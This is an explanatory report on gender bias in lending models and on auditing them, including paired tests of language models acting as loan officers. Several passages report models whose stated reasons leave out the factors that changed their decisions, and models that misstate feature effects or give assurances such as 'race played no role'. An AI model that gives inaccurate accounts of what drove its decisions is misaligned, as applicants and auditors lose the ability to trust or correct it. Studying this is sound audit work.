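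In the traditional models, the problem came from the omitted variable, as in the example above. In the machine-learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced it to how excluding gender changed training, including which features the procedure constructed and selected. The Smith School summary explains that some features help to predict repayment only in combination with gender, so they drop out when gender does. Because most borrowers are men, the model then fits patterns that hold for men, who tend to have more work experience. It therefore rates a woman with less experience as risky, as it would a man with the same experience.

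The team also tested remedies for lenders that can't put gender in the model. Removing some men's records from the training data, duplicating women's records, and choosing the model's settings with women's results in mind all reduced discrimination, with varying drawbacks. Another remedy was to estimate each applicant's gender from other features, which deliberately creates the kind of proxy that other auditors try to eliminate. This reduced discrimination further and slightly raised profits.

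Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found a similar but smaller effect in 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform. They compared the profitability of loans to women and men, which should be about equal if a lender judges risk accurately and sets interest rates accordingly. But loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were paying too much for their level of risk. Default rates alone could have misled them, because a lender that approves everyone below the same risk limit will still see more defaults in a group with more people near the limit.

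The platform withheld its risk score, so the team trained its own model on the same features. Without race or gender, this model slightly overestimated women's risk of default. Adding both attributes corrected the error, although the AUC for predicting default rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. An error that matters to one group can have almost no effect on overall accuracy. In the platform's data, women also defaulted less often than men who paid the same interest rate, which suggests that the platform's score also overestimated women's risk.

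With the corrected model, approvals would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men. But the same correction would lower approvals for Black applicants by 3 points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points, because the model without race had underestimated their risk. Using protected attributes therefore helps only the protected groups whose risk the model would otherwise overestimate.

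Andrew Selbst, a law professor quoted in MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), warns that allowing race and gender in models would let bad actors discriminate in ways that are hard to police, and worries about unintended harm to trans and nonbinary applicants. Kelley and colleagues' more modest proposal, that firms should at least be able to collect gender to measure discrimination, avoids much of this objection.

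### When is a proxy a legitimate predictor?

Many useful features on a loan application are correlated with gender. Removing all of them would leave a lender with little useful information, so the dispute is over which ones it may keep.

The lender's case is that credit decisions should depend on risk. If people with career gaps repay less often, ignoring the gap means lending to some people who are likely to default, and default hurts the borrower too. Hurlin and colleagues add that forcing equal approval rates can lead a lender to treat two equally creditworthy people differently because of their gender. US courts have accepted creditworthiness as a justification for unequal outcomes, and according to Coots and colleagues it is the only business reason they have accepted. They have rejected the argument that a group pays more because the market will bear it. (These cases predate the 2026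 rule on disparate impact.)

Critics reply that this defence covers almost everything. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that a business could claim to need any feature that improves its predictions, and that a model with enough seemingly neutral features can find accurate substitutes for a protected attribute. A feature may also record earlier discrimination. If an employer underpays women, a lender that relies on salary carries that disadvantage into its loan decisions.

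We can test whether a feature is only a stand-in for gender by checking whether it predicts repayment among women and among men separately. In the table of approvals, a career gap does predict repayment, lowering the rate from 90% to 80% in both groups. Suppose instead that 90% of men and 80% of women repay, whether or not they have gaps. Four-fifths of the people with gaps are women, so their overall repayment rate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 82%, while the rate for people without gaps is 88%. A model without gender would penalise gaps as a stand-in for gender, even though they are irrelevant once you know someone's gender.

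A feature that fails this check is hard to defend, but passing is not enough to justify using it. Salary, for example, may predict repayment equally well for women and men and still reflect unequal pay. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted less often overall because they applied to more selective departments, and the process was judged legal. They note that people tend to accept features that reflect a choice. Whether a career gap for childcare counts as a choice is a moral and legal question that can't be settled with repayment data.

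### Removing gender without strengthening its proxies

When a developer deletes a protected attribute before training, its proxies can absorb its influence. Grabowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a model of interest rates that loan officers set partly by race:

rate = β₀ − salary − race

All the variables are scaled to have an average of zero, and race is coded as positive for white applicants. Postcode has no effect on the rate, but its correlation with race is r. If a developer deletes race and retrains, the model becomes

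rate = β₀ − salary − r × postcode

The new model charges people more for living in certain neighbourhoods, although the original officers ignored postcodes.

Their solution is to train the model with the protected attribute and remove it afterwards by averaging. If y(x, z) is the full model's output for features x and gender z, the new model is

ŷ(x) = Σ_z P(z) y(x, z)

The lender runs the full model on each applicant twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and averages the outputs, weighted by each gender's share of the population. It doesn't need to know the applicant's gender. Because the full model was trained with gender as an input, it could capture gender's influence directly instead of through the proxies. Hurlin and colleagues describe an earlier version by Pope and Sydnor (2011), who fit a regression with the protected attribute and then use only the coefficients of the other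 features.

In the population where career gaps are irrelevant, the full model predicts 90% for men and 80% for women. If there are equal numbers of men and women, averaging the two predictions gives everyone 85%, with or without a gap, so the unfair penalty disappears. Where gaps matter within each gender, the averaged predictions keep the penalty for them. If a feature such as salary is itself a product of discrimination, Grabowicz and colleagues propose correcting it in the same way before using it.

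In the first population, however, the method overestimates women's repayment rate and underestimates men's. If women repay more often, as on the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, it does the reverse, and women are charged for a risk they don't pose. Averaging prevents a model from using proxies for gender, but it doesn't make prices match each group's risk. A lender has to choose between these two goals, and it needs gender in its training data for either one.

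### Whether people notice a proxy

An explanation that lists a feature such as "husband" or "career gap" helps only if the reader recognises that feature as a proxy for gender. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 US participants recruited online. Participants saw each loan applicant with a model's prediction of whether the applicant would repay on time, then made their own prediction.

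The applications came from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The team added an invented gender to each one and trained a model that was biased against women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The model had used university as a proxy for gender. About three-fifths of the participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

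The study had six groups, three with explanations and three without. Participants first judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men. The team then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women, while the rest got only a general warning about proxies. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

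Before the disclosures, explanations made participants who saw gender more likely to call the model unfair, but did not significantly change that likelihood for participants who saw universities. In both groups, explanations made participants' own decisions less fair to women. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of women whom participants expected to repay. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

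| Change | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations, before any disclosure | −13* | −7* |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | +6 | +3 |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | +8* | +7* |
| Disclosing the bias and which universities are linked to women, without explanations | n/a | +8 |
| Disclosing the bias and which universities are linked to women, with explanations | n/a | +10* |

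The first row is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes explanations will protect applicants. Participants who saw that gender counted against a woman were more likely to recognise the unfairness, but they also followed the model more closely. One possible reason, based on the written comments, is that some people took the explanation as a justification for the model's bias. They saw a low score for a women's college and concluded that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

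Telling participants about the bias and the link to universities helped them recognise the problem. When combined with explanations, it also made their decisions fairer, but this improvement mostly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Participants given both the explanations and this information did not make significantly fairer decisions than those given neither.

The later gains are also less certain than the initial harm. Everyone received a disclosure between the two rounds, so some or all of the gains could have come from practice or from answering the survey's question about fairness. The participants were not loan officers, and each judged only five women per round. Still, the first row compares separate groups that differed only in whether they saw explanations, and the result came out the same way for gender and for universities.

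Goyal and colleagues relate this to two earlier experiments. Wang, Liang and Yin found in a 2023 study of rental housing that explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after the model's predictions were removed. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl found in 2022 that people thought a model was less fair when they saw a protected feature highlighted. People who thought the model was less fair overrode it more often, even when this made the outcome less fair. A reviewer's impression that a model is unfair is therefore a poor substitute for measuring who gets loans.

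## Paired loan applications and the reasons language models give

In a paired test of a loan model, researchers submit each application twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, with everything else the same. This tests whether gender changes the decision, just as moving a husky from grass to snow tests whether the background changes a wolf classifier's output. The method also works on a language model acting as a loan officer, which reads the application as text and gives its reasons in words. Researchers can check whether those reasons mention gender in the cases where gender changed the decision.

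### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose an auditor submits 2,000 applications in both versions, with these invented results.

| | Approved as a man | Refused as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as a woman | 1,150 | 65 |
| Refused as a woman | 35 | 750 |

The model approves 60.75% of the women's versions and 59.25% of the men's. The decision flipped for 100 of the 2,000 applications, with 65 approved only in the woman's version and 35 only in the man's. These account for the difference of 1.5 percentage points, since (65 − 35)/2,000 = 1.5%.

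McNemar's test shows whether such an imbalance could easily be chance. If gender made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. With b flips in favour of the woman and c in favour of the man, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the test statistic is 30²/100 = 9, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. An auditor who treated the two versions as 2,000 women and 2,000 unrelated men would get a p-value of about 0.33 and probably see no problem. Unrelated applicants differ in income and debts, and that variation would hide a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

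The test detects only an imbalance between the two directions of flip. If 50 decisions had flipped each way, the statistic would be zero, even if the model favoured women for car loans and men for business loans, so the auditor should look at the flips as well as the p-value. With an ordinary scorecard, even one flip proves that gender changed a decision. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same application may get different decisions if it is submitted twice. Submitting some identical copies shows how many flips to expect from this randomness alone.

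Counting flips also misses changes too small to alter a decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) audits a language model's mortgage decisions by race. It allows the model to answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny, and records the gap between the model's internal scores for the two letters. That gap can shrink for one group while every answer stays "A".

### What the pairs leave out

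Changing "female" to "male" in an application doesn't change the other features that might have been different if the applicant had lived as a man. The scorecard that deducts 30 points for a career gap would pass a paired test with no changed decisions, even though women score 18 points lower on it on average. The lending platform's model that Coots and colleagues audited would also pass, since it didn't use gender, even though it overestimated women's risk.

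Some pairs are also unrealistic. An application might mention a husband, maternity leave or a women's college. If the auditor changes only the gender field, the man's version is unusual, and this may affect the model's decision. If the auditor changes those details too, the versions differ in more than gender. Changing first names causes a similar problem, because names can also suggest age, class or ethnicity.

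### Seven language models as loan officers

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, all released in 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Each model reasoned step by step, then approved or rejected the application. The team looked for factors that shift a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They call these factors "unverbalized biases", where "bias" means any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

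Their search is automatic, so nobody has to suspect gender in advance.

1. Sort the applications into ten groups and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might sway a biased loan officer. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. Have a second language model write two versions of each application for each factor, and discard factors whose versions differ in other ways. For loans, 152 of the 256 proposed factors survived this check and the removal of duplicates.
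3. Drop any factor that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
4. Run the pairs, starting with 200 applications and adding more in stages. Drop a factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs whose decision flipped.
5. Apply McNemar's test, but divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors tested. Without this correction, a test of 80 harmless factors would flag about four of them.

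The table shows the results for gender, in percentage points. A dash means that the team reported no unstated effect.

| Model | "Favors female" | "Favors male" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| QwQ-32B | +2.2 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.1 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – |

The column headings are the guesses tested in the search. Each number is the approval rate for the version that fits the guess minus the rate for the opposite version. Under "favors male", −2.7 means that Gemini approved men 2.7 points less often than women. Both columns show a preference for women, which five of the seven models had. A 2-point preference would change a net 50 decisions in 2,500. The preference is also disparate treatment, because the US ban on considering sex protects men too.

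The dashes for the other two models don't show that gender had no effect on their decisions. Gemma 3 27B's answers mentioned gender too often for it to count as an unstated factor, and the search can drop a factor for that reason before testing its effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, either the effect was not significant or the search did not test it.

The effect sizes are rough estimates. Reporting only significant effects and stopping a test early when the evidence looks strong both tend to inflate them. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 (−0.9 to +4.2) and Grok (−0.4 to +4.6) include zero, but the team calculated them with a formula for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing and makes them too wide. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing, so it is the better guide to whether there is an effect.

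The search also found factors that few auditors would have thought to test. The two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than casual ones with the same finances. Gemma 3 27B approved applications in flawless English 4.8 points more often than ones with mistakes.

One flipped pair shows how a model can leave the deciding factor out of its reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 read an application from a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When the applicant was Caucasian, it called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised possible fraud and rejected the loan. When the applicant was African American, it called the same income strong and approved the loan. Either answer looks reasonable alone, and an applicant would see only one of them. Across the pairs that varied ethnicity, Claude approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often,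 but cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped cases.

### How reliable the search is

The 30% threshold is generous to the models. A factor can be missing from almost 70% of the flipped pairs and still count as mentioned, and a mention in either of the two answers is enough. The team also counts mentions that dismiss the factor. Grok's reasoning sometimes called an applicant's demographics "irrelevant to financial underwriting", which helped it look like the most transparent of the seven models. If demographics did affect the decision, that statement would be more misleading than not mentioning them. The exact threshold matters less, because only 8.2% of the rates measured on flipped pairs were between 20% and 40%.

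To test the search, the team planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to approve or reject applications according to each of 20 factors, in both directions. In half of the instructions, they told the model to keep the factor out of its reasoning, and in the other half they told it to cite the factor openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), always with the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the language model that checks for mentions misclassified the reasoning as citing the factor.

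This is a fairly easy test. The model had hidden instructions to "always" approve one kind of applicant, which should produce an effect far larger than 2 points. The team also chose factors that the search had already proposed, so the 85% doesn't measure how often the search would propose the right factor.

The team ran the whole loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B and found an effect of gender in all five runs, of English proficiency in four, and of minority ethnicity in only two. The model that checks for mentions agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 answers. In most of the disagreements, the model flagged a mention and the judges didn't.

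Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The search can find only the factors it generates, and its strict threshold misses small effects. Two versions may differ in more than the intended factor even after the quality check. The check for mentions doesn't catch reasoning that refers to a proxy for gender. A factor missing from the reasons may still be legitimate, so a person has to judge whether it is.

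Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, gave no fuller reasons in the loan task than an ordinary model built on the same base. Each had three unstated biases, and each mentioned about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions, by the generous standard above. The reasoning model had an unstated preference for women, while the ordinary one had an unstated preference for formal writing. An earlier study by Chua and Evans did find an advantage for reasoning models, which acknowledged the influence of artificial hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for ordinary models.

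### Newer models and a contrary result

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 18 models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 5. Each model rated an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100, ten times for each of the 32 combinations of the applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education. The applicant's finances were the same every time.

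Women scored 0.53 points higher than men on average (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.81). Sixteen of the 18 models favoured women, ten of them significantly. The preference therefore seems to have persisted since the 2025 models, but it is small compared with an average rating of 77. It would change few decisions unless many applicants scored close to the cut-off. The study used a single, fairly strong financial profile, and results might differ for weaker applicants. The models gave only a number, so the study doesn't show whether newer models mention gender in their reasons.

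Nobody has established why the models favour women. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

In *MASCA*, Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues (2025) report the closest result in the opposite direction. They built a credit assessor from several cooperating language models and ran it on German Credit applications. Changing the gender on 115 applications from male to female altered 14 outcomes and lowered accuracy from 65.22% to 58.26%. The system also gave lower confidence scores when it approved women.

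The accuracy figures imply that 11 of the 14 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one and 3 did the reverse. They don't show whether approvals rose or fell, because a wrong answer can be an undeserved refusal or an undeserved approval. Some of the changes may also come from random variation between runs. The lower confidence scores are a reason to look further, but these results are weak evidence that the system refused women more often.

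The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked to decide. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring, models chose women more often than men with identical résumés but recommended lower pay for them. A lender's model could approve more women but charge them higher interest, so an auditor should use the pairs to test the loan terms as well as the approval decision.

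### Three kinds of evidence about one refusal

Suppose a language model scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and approves those above 60. It deducts 4 points from women's scores. Half of the applicants are women, and the average score is 75. A woman with heavy debts scores 58.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Reason the model states | Her debts are too high. |
| Attribution, compared with the average applicant | Debts −15, gender −2 |
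| Paired test | As a man she would score 62 and get the loan. |

All three are correct. With ordinary debts she would have scored 73, so the stated reason is true and matches the largest attribution. But a man with the same debts would have got the loan, which neither the stated reason nor a list of the largest attributions would reveal. The paired test reveals this but gives no information about her debts.

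The paired test also needs far fewer model calls. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) estimated SHAP values for language models that predicted whether LendingClub borrowers would repay. With 21 features, this took about 440 calls per borrower, while a single pair takes two.

They also asked three small models how each feature affects repayment. All three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values matched this answer for two of the models, but Gemma 2 tended to predict a higher likelihood of repayment at high ratios.

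In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, an overlapping team (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) counted such mismatches. They asked four small models whether each of 12 numerical loan features had a positive, negative or neutral effect, then compared the answers with the correlation between each feature and its SHAP values. When the prompt also asked for a brief explanation, Gemma 2's answers matched for 8 features, Llama 3.2's and Mistral's for 7 each, and Qwen 2.5's for 3, compared with the 4 that random guessing would match on average.

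The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The prompt asked what effect a feature would have on the task, not on the model's own predictions, so a model could describe lending correctly and still get its own behaviour wrong. The SHAP values were also rough, because the team averaged over only four random feature orders. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the loan data had no gender field. Still, the results are a good reason to test a model's account of its own predictions before accepting it.

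### Refusal letters written from SHAP scores

A lender can instead compute SHAP values for a conventional credit model and have a language model put them into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that language models are better suited to putting attributions into words than to working them out. But putting them into words can introduce new errors.

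*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes an applicant with an income of $92,000 who asked for a loan of $92,000. The credit model predicted a 94% risk of default. Attribution scores combining SHAP and LIME showed that the size of the loan raised the predicted risk most. A small language model, given these scores, wrote an explanation that attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture. All three had lowered the predicted risk, and the explanation never mentioned the size of the loan.

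This is one case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. The researchers propose three automatic checks that would have caught it: every feature the text mentions must be among those supplied, the direction the text gives for each feature must match its score, and the text must mention the most important feature.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured whether such errors fall equally on different groups. To study credit decisions, they trained a model on the German Credit data without sex, age or foreign-worker status and sampled 100 refused applicants. Five language models then wrote an explanation of each refusal from the applicant's details and three largest SHAP values. The team repeated this with the protected attributes disclosed, withheld, or changed one at a time.

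With the attributes disclosed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.0% of the features it explained and GPT-4.1 for 92.7%, but GPT-4o mini for only 60.5%. Across this and three other datasets, most errors were what the researchers call "plausible falsehoods", in which a favourable feature is given as a reason for refusal. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, though most people would expect the opposite.

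Such errors can affect one group more even when the language model ignores the group. GPT-4o mini tended to present the checking account as the main reason, whatever the SHAP values showed. It was the main reason for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women. As a result, the model identified the main reason correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. (In this dataset, the group labelled "women" probably includes single men.)

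Hiding the applicant's sex doesn't fix errors that come from the other features and has sometimes made them worse. In a dataset of Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini stated 95.6% of women's feature values correctly when given their sex and 84.2% when not.

Other differences came from the label itself. When the team listed older credit applicants as 25, GPT-4o mini's explanations became slightly more negative. Their average score, which compares counts of positive and negative words on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.04 to −0.03. The word list was made for product reviews and counts "risk" as negative, so the score is a crude measure of how a refusal letter would sound to an applicant.

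In another dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of rejected non-white law school applicants and 12% of rejected white ones that race and gender had played no role. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with this assurance covered 10.7% of the applicant's other features, compared with 23.6% for those without it.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models, showed no significant differences between groups when the team withheld the protected attributes. The credit sample had just 60 men and 40 women, so the team could have missed smaller differences.

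## What an explanation can and cannot justify

A feature attribution explains why a model gave a particular output, but not whether the model is sound or the decision was right. People often use attributions to justify both. A developer might show a heatmap to argue that a wolf classifier is ready for use, and a lender might list the features behind a loan refusal to defend it.

### Right answers for bad reasons

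Suppose a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, and it labels a photograph of a wolf on snow "wolf". The label is correct, and an attribution that highlights the snow correctly explains why the classifier chose it, but the classifier would have given a husky in the same place the same label.

Someone who recognises the wolf in the photograph has a good reason, independent of the classifier, to accept the label. The attribution to snow means the classifier's prediction is only weak evidence for the label, but it doesn't show that the label is false.

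A sound model can also make decisions that turn out badly. If a lender refuses all applicants with an estimated 30% risk of default, and its estimates are accurate, 70% of those applicants would have repaid. A faithful attribution can show which features raised one applicant's estimated risk, but not whether she would have repaid.

A loan decision can be wrong because of the reason behind it. Suppose a model takes 4 points off women's scores and refuses anyone below 60. A woman with heavy debts scores 40. The same application from a man would have scored 44 and also been refused. The model still used her sex, which can be unlawful even when it doesn't change the decision.

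### Testing the asymmetry argument

Attributions seem able to refute a justification but not to establish one. The claim that a classifier recognises wolves by the animal itself applies to every photograph it will ever receive. One confirmed case of reliance on snow contradicts the claim, while one map that highlights the wolf's head is only a single case consistent with it.

The word "confirmed" is essential. In an imaginary set of 1,000 classifiers, 200 rely on snow. A map highlights the snow for half of those 200 and, because maps produce false alarms, for a fifth of the other 800.

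| | Relies on snow | Doesn't rely on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Map highlights the snow | 100 | 160 |
| Map highlights only the animal | 100 | 640 |

Only 100 of the 260 classifiers with a suspicious map (38%) rely on snow, so a suspicious map is reason to investigate a classifier but not to reject it. Suppose the auditor then tests these classifiers by pasting animals onto new backgrounds, and the test catches 95% of those that rely on snow and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 97 of the 260, and 95 of those would rely on snow. Most of the evidence against trusting a flagged classifier would therefore come from the test, with the map used only to decide what to test.

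A clean map is weak evidence too. Of the 740 classifiers with a clean map, 100 rely on snow, so a clean map only lowers the probability of this from 20% to 14%. If the auditor runs the swap test on these classifiers as well, fewer than 1% of those that pass will rely on snow. Passing the test shows that a classifier probably doesn't rely on snow in photographs like these, but not that it ignores collars, signatures or anything else nobody tested.

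One confirmed shortcut is enough to reject the claim that a classifier is sound, but a test that finds no shortcut rules out only the feature tested.

Clean attributions are especially weak evidence that a loan model is fair. The invented scorecards showed that a correctly calculated attribution for gender can be zero or near zero when the harm comes from a proxy, the penalty affects only a small subgroup, or the reference population contains only women.

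Confirming that a model relies on gender shows that it treats applicants differently because of gender, but this may not harm women. In the simulations by Kelley and colleagues, using gender reduced discrimination against women. To learn who benefits, the auditor has to look at the model's decisions.

In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call post hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same criteria to every group. They argue that fairness in this sense depends on what would happen if the protected attribute were different, and that we can't determine this from observed data without assumptions about cause and effect. Their argument is convincing when the question is what a woman's work history would have been had she lived as a man. It is less convincing when the question is whether the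 model uses the gender field, because an auditor who can query the model can test that by changing the field.

An example with two loan applicants shows why attributions are useful. The applicants differ only in their protected group and both are approved, so comparing outcomes reveals no problem. Yet the explanations indicate that the model penalised one more heavily for debt and counted income more in the other's favour. An auditor could then test for this specific difference, perhaps among applicants closer to the cut-off.

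### The case for trusting explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that people usually know something about the subject and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it. A doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu can judge whether that reasoning makes sense for the patient. Without the explanation, the doctor has to accept or ignore the prediction based on the model's past accuracy.

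They would also reject certainty as the standard of comparison. Developers have to use whatever evidence they have to decide whether to deploy a model, and held-out accuracy can mislead them badly, as it did for the newsgroup classifier.

Explanations can help people choose the better of two models without showing that either is good enough to use. "Why Should I Trust You?" reports a newsgroup study in which most workers picked the better of two classifiers from the explanations, but that classifier still got almost a third of the web pages wrong.

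Another defence is that all explanations are partial, including human ones. A loan officer who says "your debts are too high" leaves out almost everything else about the application, but we don't usually call that explanation false. On this view, an attribution should be judged by whether what it includes is true.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give this defence a more exact form. They argue that faithfulness means making an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but that an attribution doesn't come with a fixed claim. If an explanation names the snow, it might mean that the label depended on the snow, or that the snow was enough to produce the label. Researchers have a separate measure for each reading:

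comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

R is the set of features in the explanation, and s is the probability of the label that the model gave to the original input x. High comprehensiveness is good because removing the features in R lowers that probability, and a low sufficiency value is good because those features alone keep it high.

Take two invented classifiers that both give a wolf on snow a probability of 0.90. The explanation under test is "snow".

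| | Snow alone | Animal alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both snow and animal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 (good) | 0.80 (bad) |
| Needs only one of them | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 (bad) | 0 (good) |

The explanation "snow" correctly names something the first classifier's label depended on, although the snow alone wasn't enough to produce that label. For the second classifier, the snow was enough to produce the label, but the label didn't depend on it. Neither measure is mistaken, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between such measures should depend on what the explanation is for.

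An attribution can be accurate even if it leaves things out, so incompleteness alone is no reason to dismiss it. But an accurate explanation isn't evidence that the model is sound. "The label depended on the snow" is an accurate explanation of the wolf classifier's output, and that dependence is the classifier's flaw.

### Intuition, simpler models and interested parties

Ribeiro and colleagues rely on the reader to recognise a bad reason for a prediction. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018) question how far intuition can do this. They distinguish models whose rules nobody can read from models whose rules are readable but make no intuitive sense. An explanation helps with the first problem, but the rule it reveals may still make no sense to the reader.

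Snow is an easy case because everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf, but loan features are harder to judge. One decision tree trained on the German Credit data relied partly on whether an applicant had a telephone. A telephone might indicate a settled home or just money to spare, and one can invent a plausible argument for or against using it. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that people hadn't thought of, so a reader who rejects every surprising feature will reject some good ones. Accepting every familiar feature would let in proxies, a mistake some participants made in the study by Goyal and colleagues when they took a women's college for a bad college.

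Selbst and Barocas recommend looking beyond the model to how its developers built it, including what they chose to predict, where the data came from and why they kept or dropped particular features. Records of these choices can supply reasons that an attribution can't. They might show that the developers had checked separately for women and men whether having a telephone predicts repayment.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be equivalent to the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some inputs. Rudin recommends using models simple enough to read instead, and finds that they are often about as accurate as black boxes on structured data with meaningful features, such as a loan application.

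If that holds for a given lender, the case for a readable scorecard is strong. An auditor can find a deduction for women by reading it, without choosing a reference population or a way to remove features. But the career-gap scorecard is just as readable, and its unequal results come from a feature that may look reasonable. Readable models remove the doubt about faithfulness, but someone still has to make the judgement about proxies. Photographs are also a harder case, because a single pixel means very little and there is no short list of features to put on a scorecard.

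The person giving an explanation may also want the reader to reach a particular conclusion, a problem Bordt and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Unlike a developer debugging a wolf classifier, a lender defending a refusal has a reason to choose a flattering explanation, and post hoc methods give it many to choose from. With the four reference populations, two ways of removing a feature and three output scales described earlier, a lender could calculate 24 gender attributions for one woman and publish the smallest. She couldn't prove that figure wrong, because no single choice is correct for every purpose.

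Besides selective reporting, another risk is that people can build discriminatory models that look fair in LIME and SHAP explanations, as Slack and colleagues (2020) showed in work cited by Popoola and Sheppard.

An attribution that shows no bias deserves little weight when it comes from an interested party such as the lender. An incriminating one deserves more weight than usual, because a lender has no obvious motive to invent evidence against itself. A regulator could help by fixing the attribution method and the reference population in advance. Letting an outside auditor query the model would be better still, since the auditor could then run paired tests without depending on the lender's explanation.

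### The reasons a US lender must give

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit.

The official interpretation of Regulation B, which Shanklin and colleagues examine, requires the reasons in these notices to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it may choose its own method of selecting reasons and doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty itself did not change.

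The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The two methods can yield different factors, as in this invented case.

| Factor | This applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 points | 45 | 50 |
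| Savings | 10 points | 30 | 45 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is 25 points short on income and 20 on savings, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 30 points short on income and 35 on savings, so savings is the main reason. Both answers comply with the regulation.

Congress expected that lenders who had to give reasons in these notices would be less likely to discriminate, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve or correct errors. Both purposes require the reasons to be true, but true reasons aren't enough to deter discrimination. The paired tests of loan applications showed that a notice can truthfully name a woman's debts even when a smaller deduction for gender made the difference between approval and denial.

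### A Shapley procedure for refusal notices

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure first groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant would understand. It then calculates the difference in predicted log odds of default between the applicant and an approved reference profile. Shapley values divide this difference among the factors as they switch, one at a time, from the reference's values to the applicant's. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

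Shanklin and colleagues test this on an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of her available credit) together add 4 to her log odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments (delinquency) add 3, and credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share of the difference | Fall in log odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
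| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
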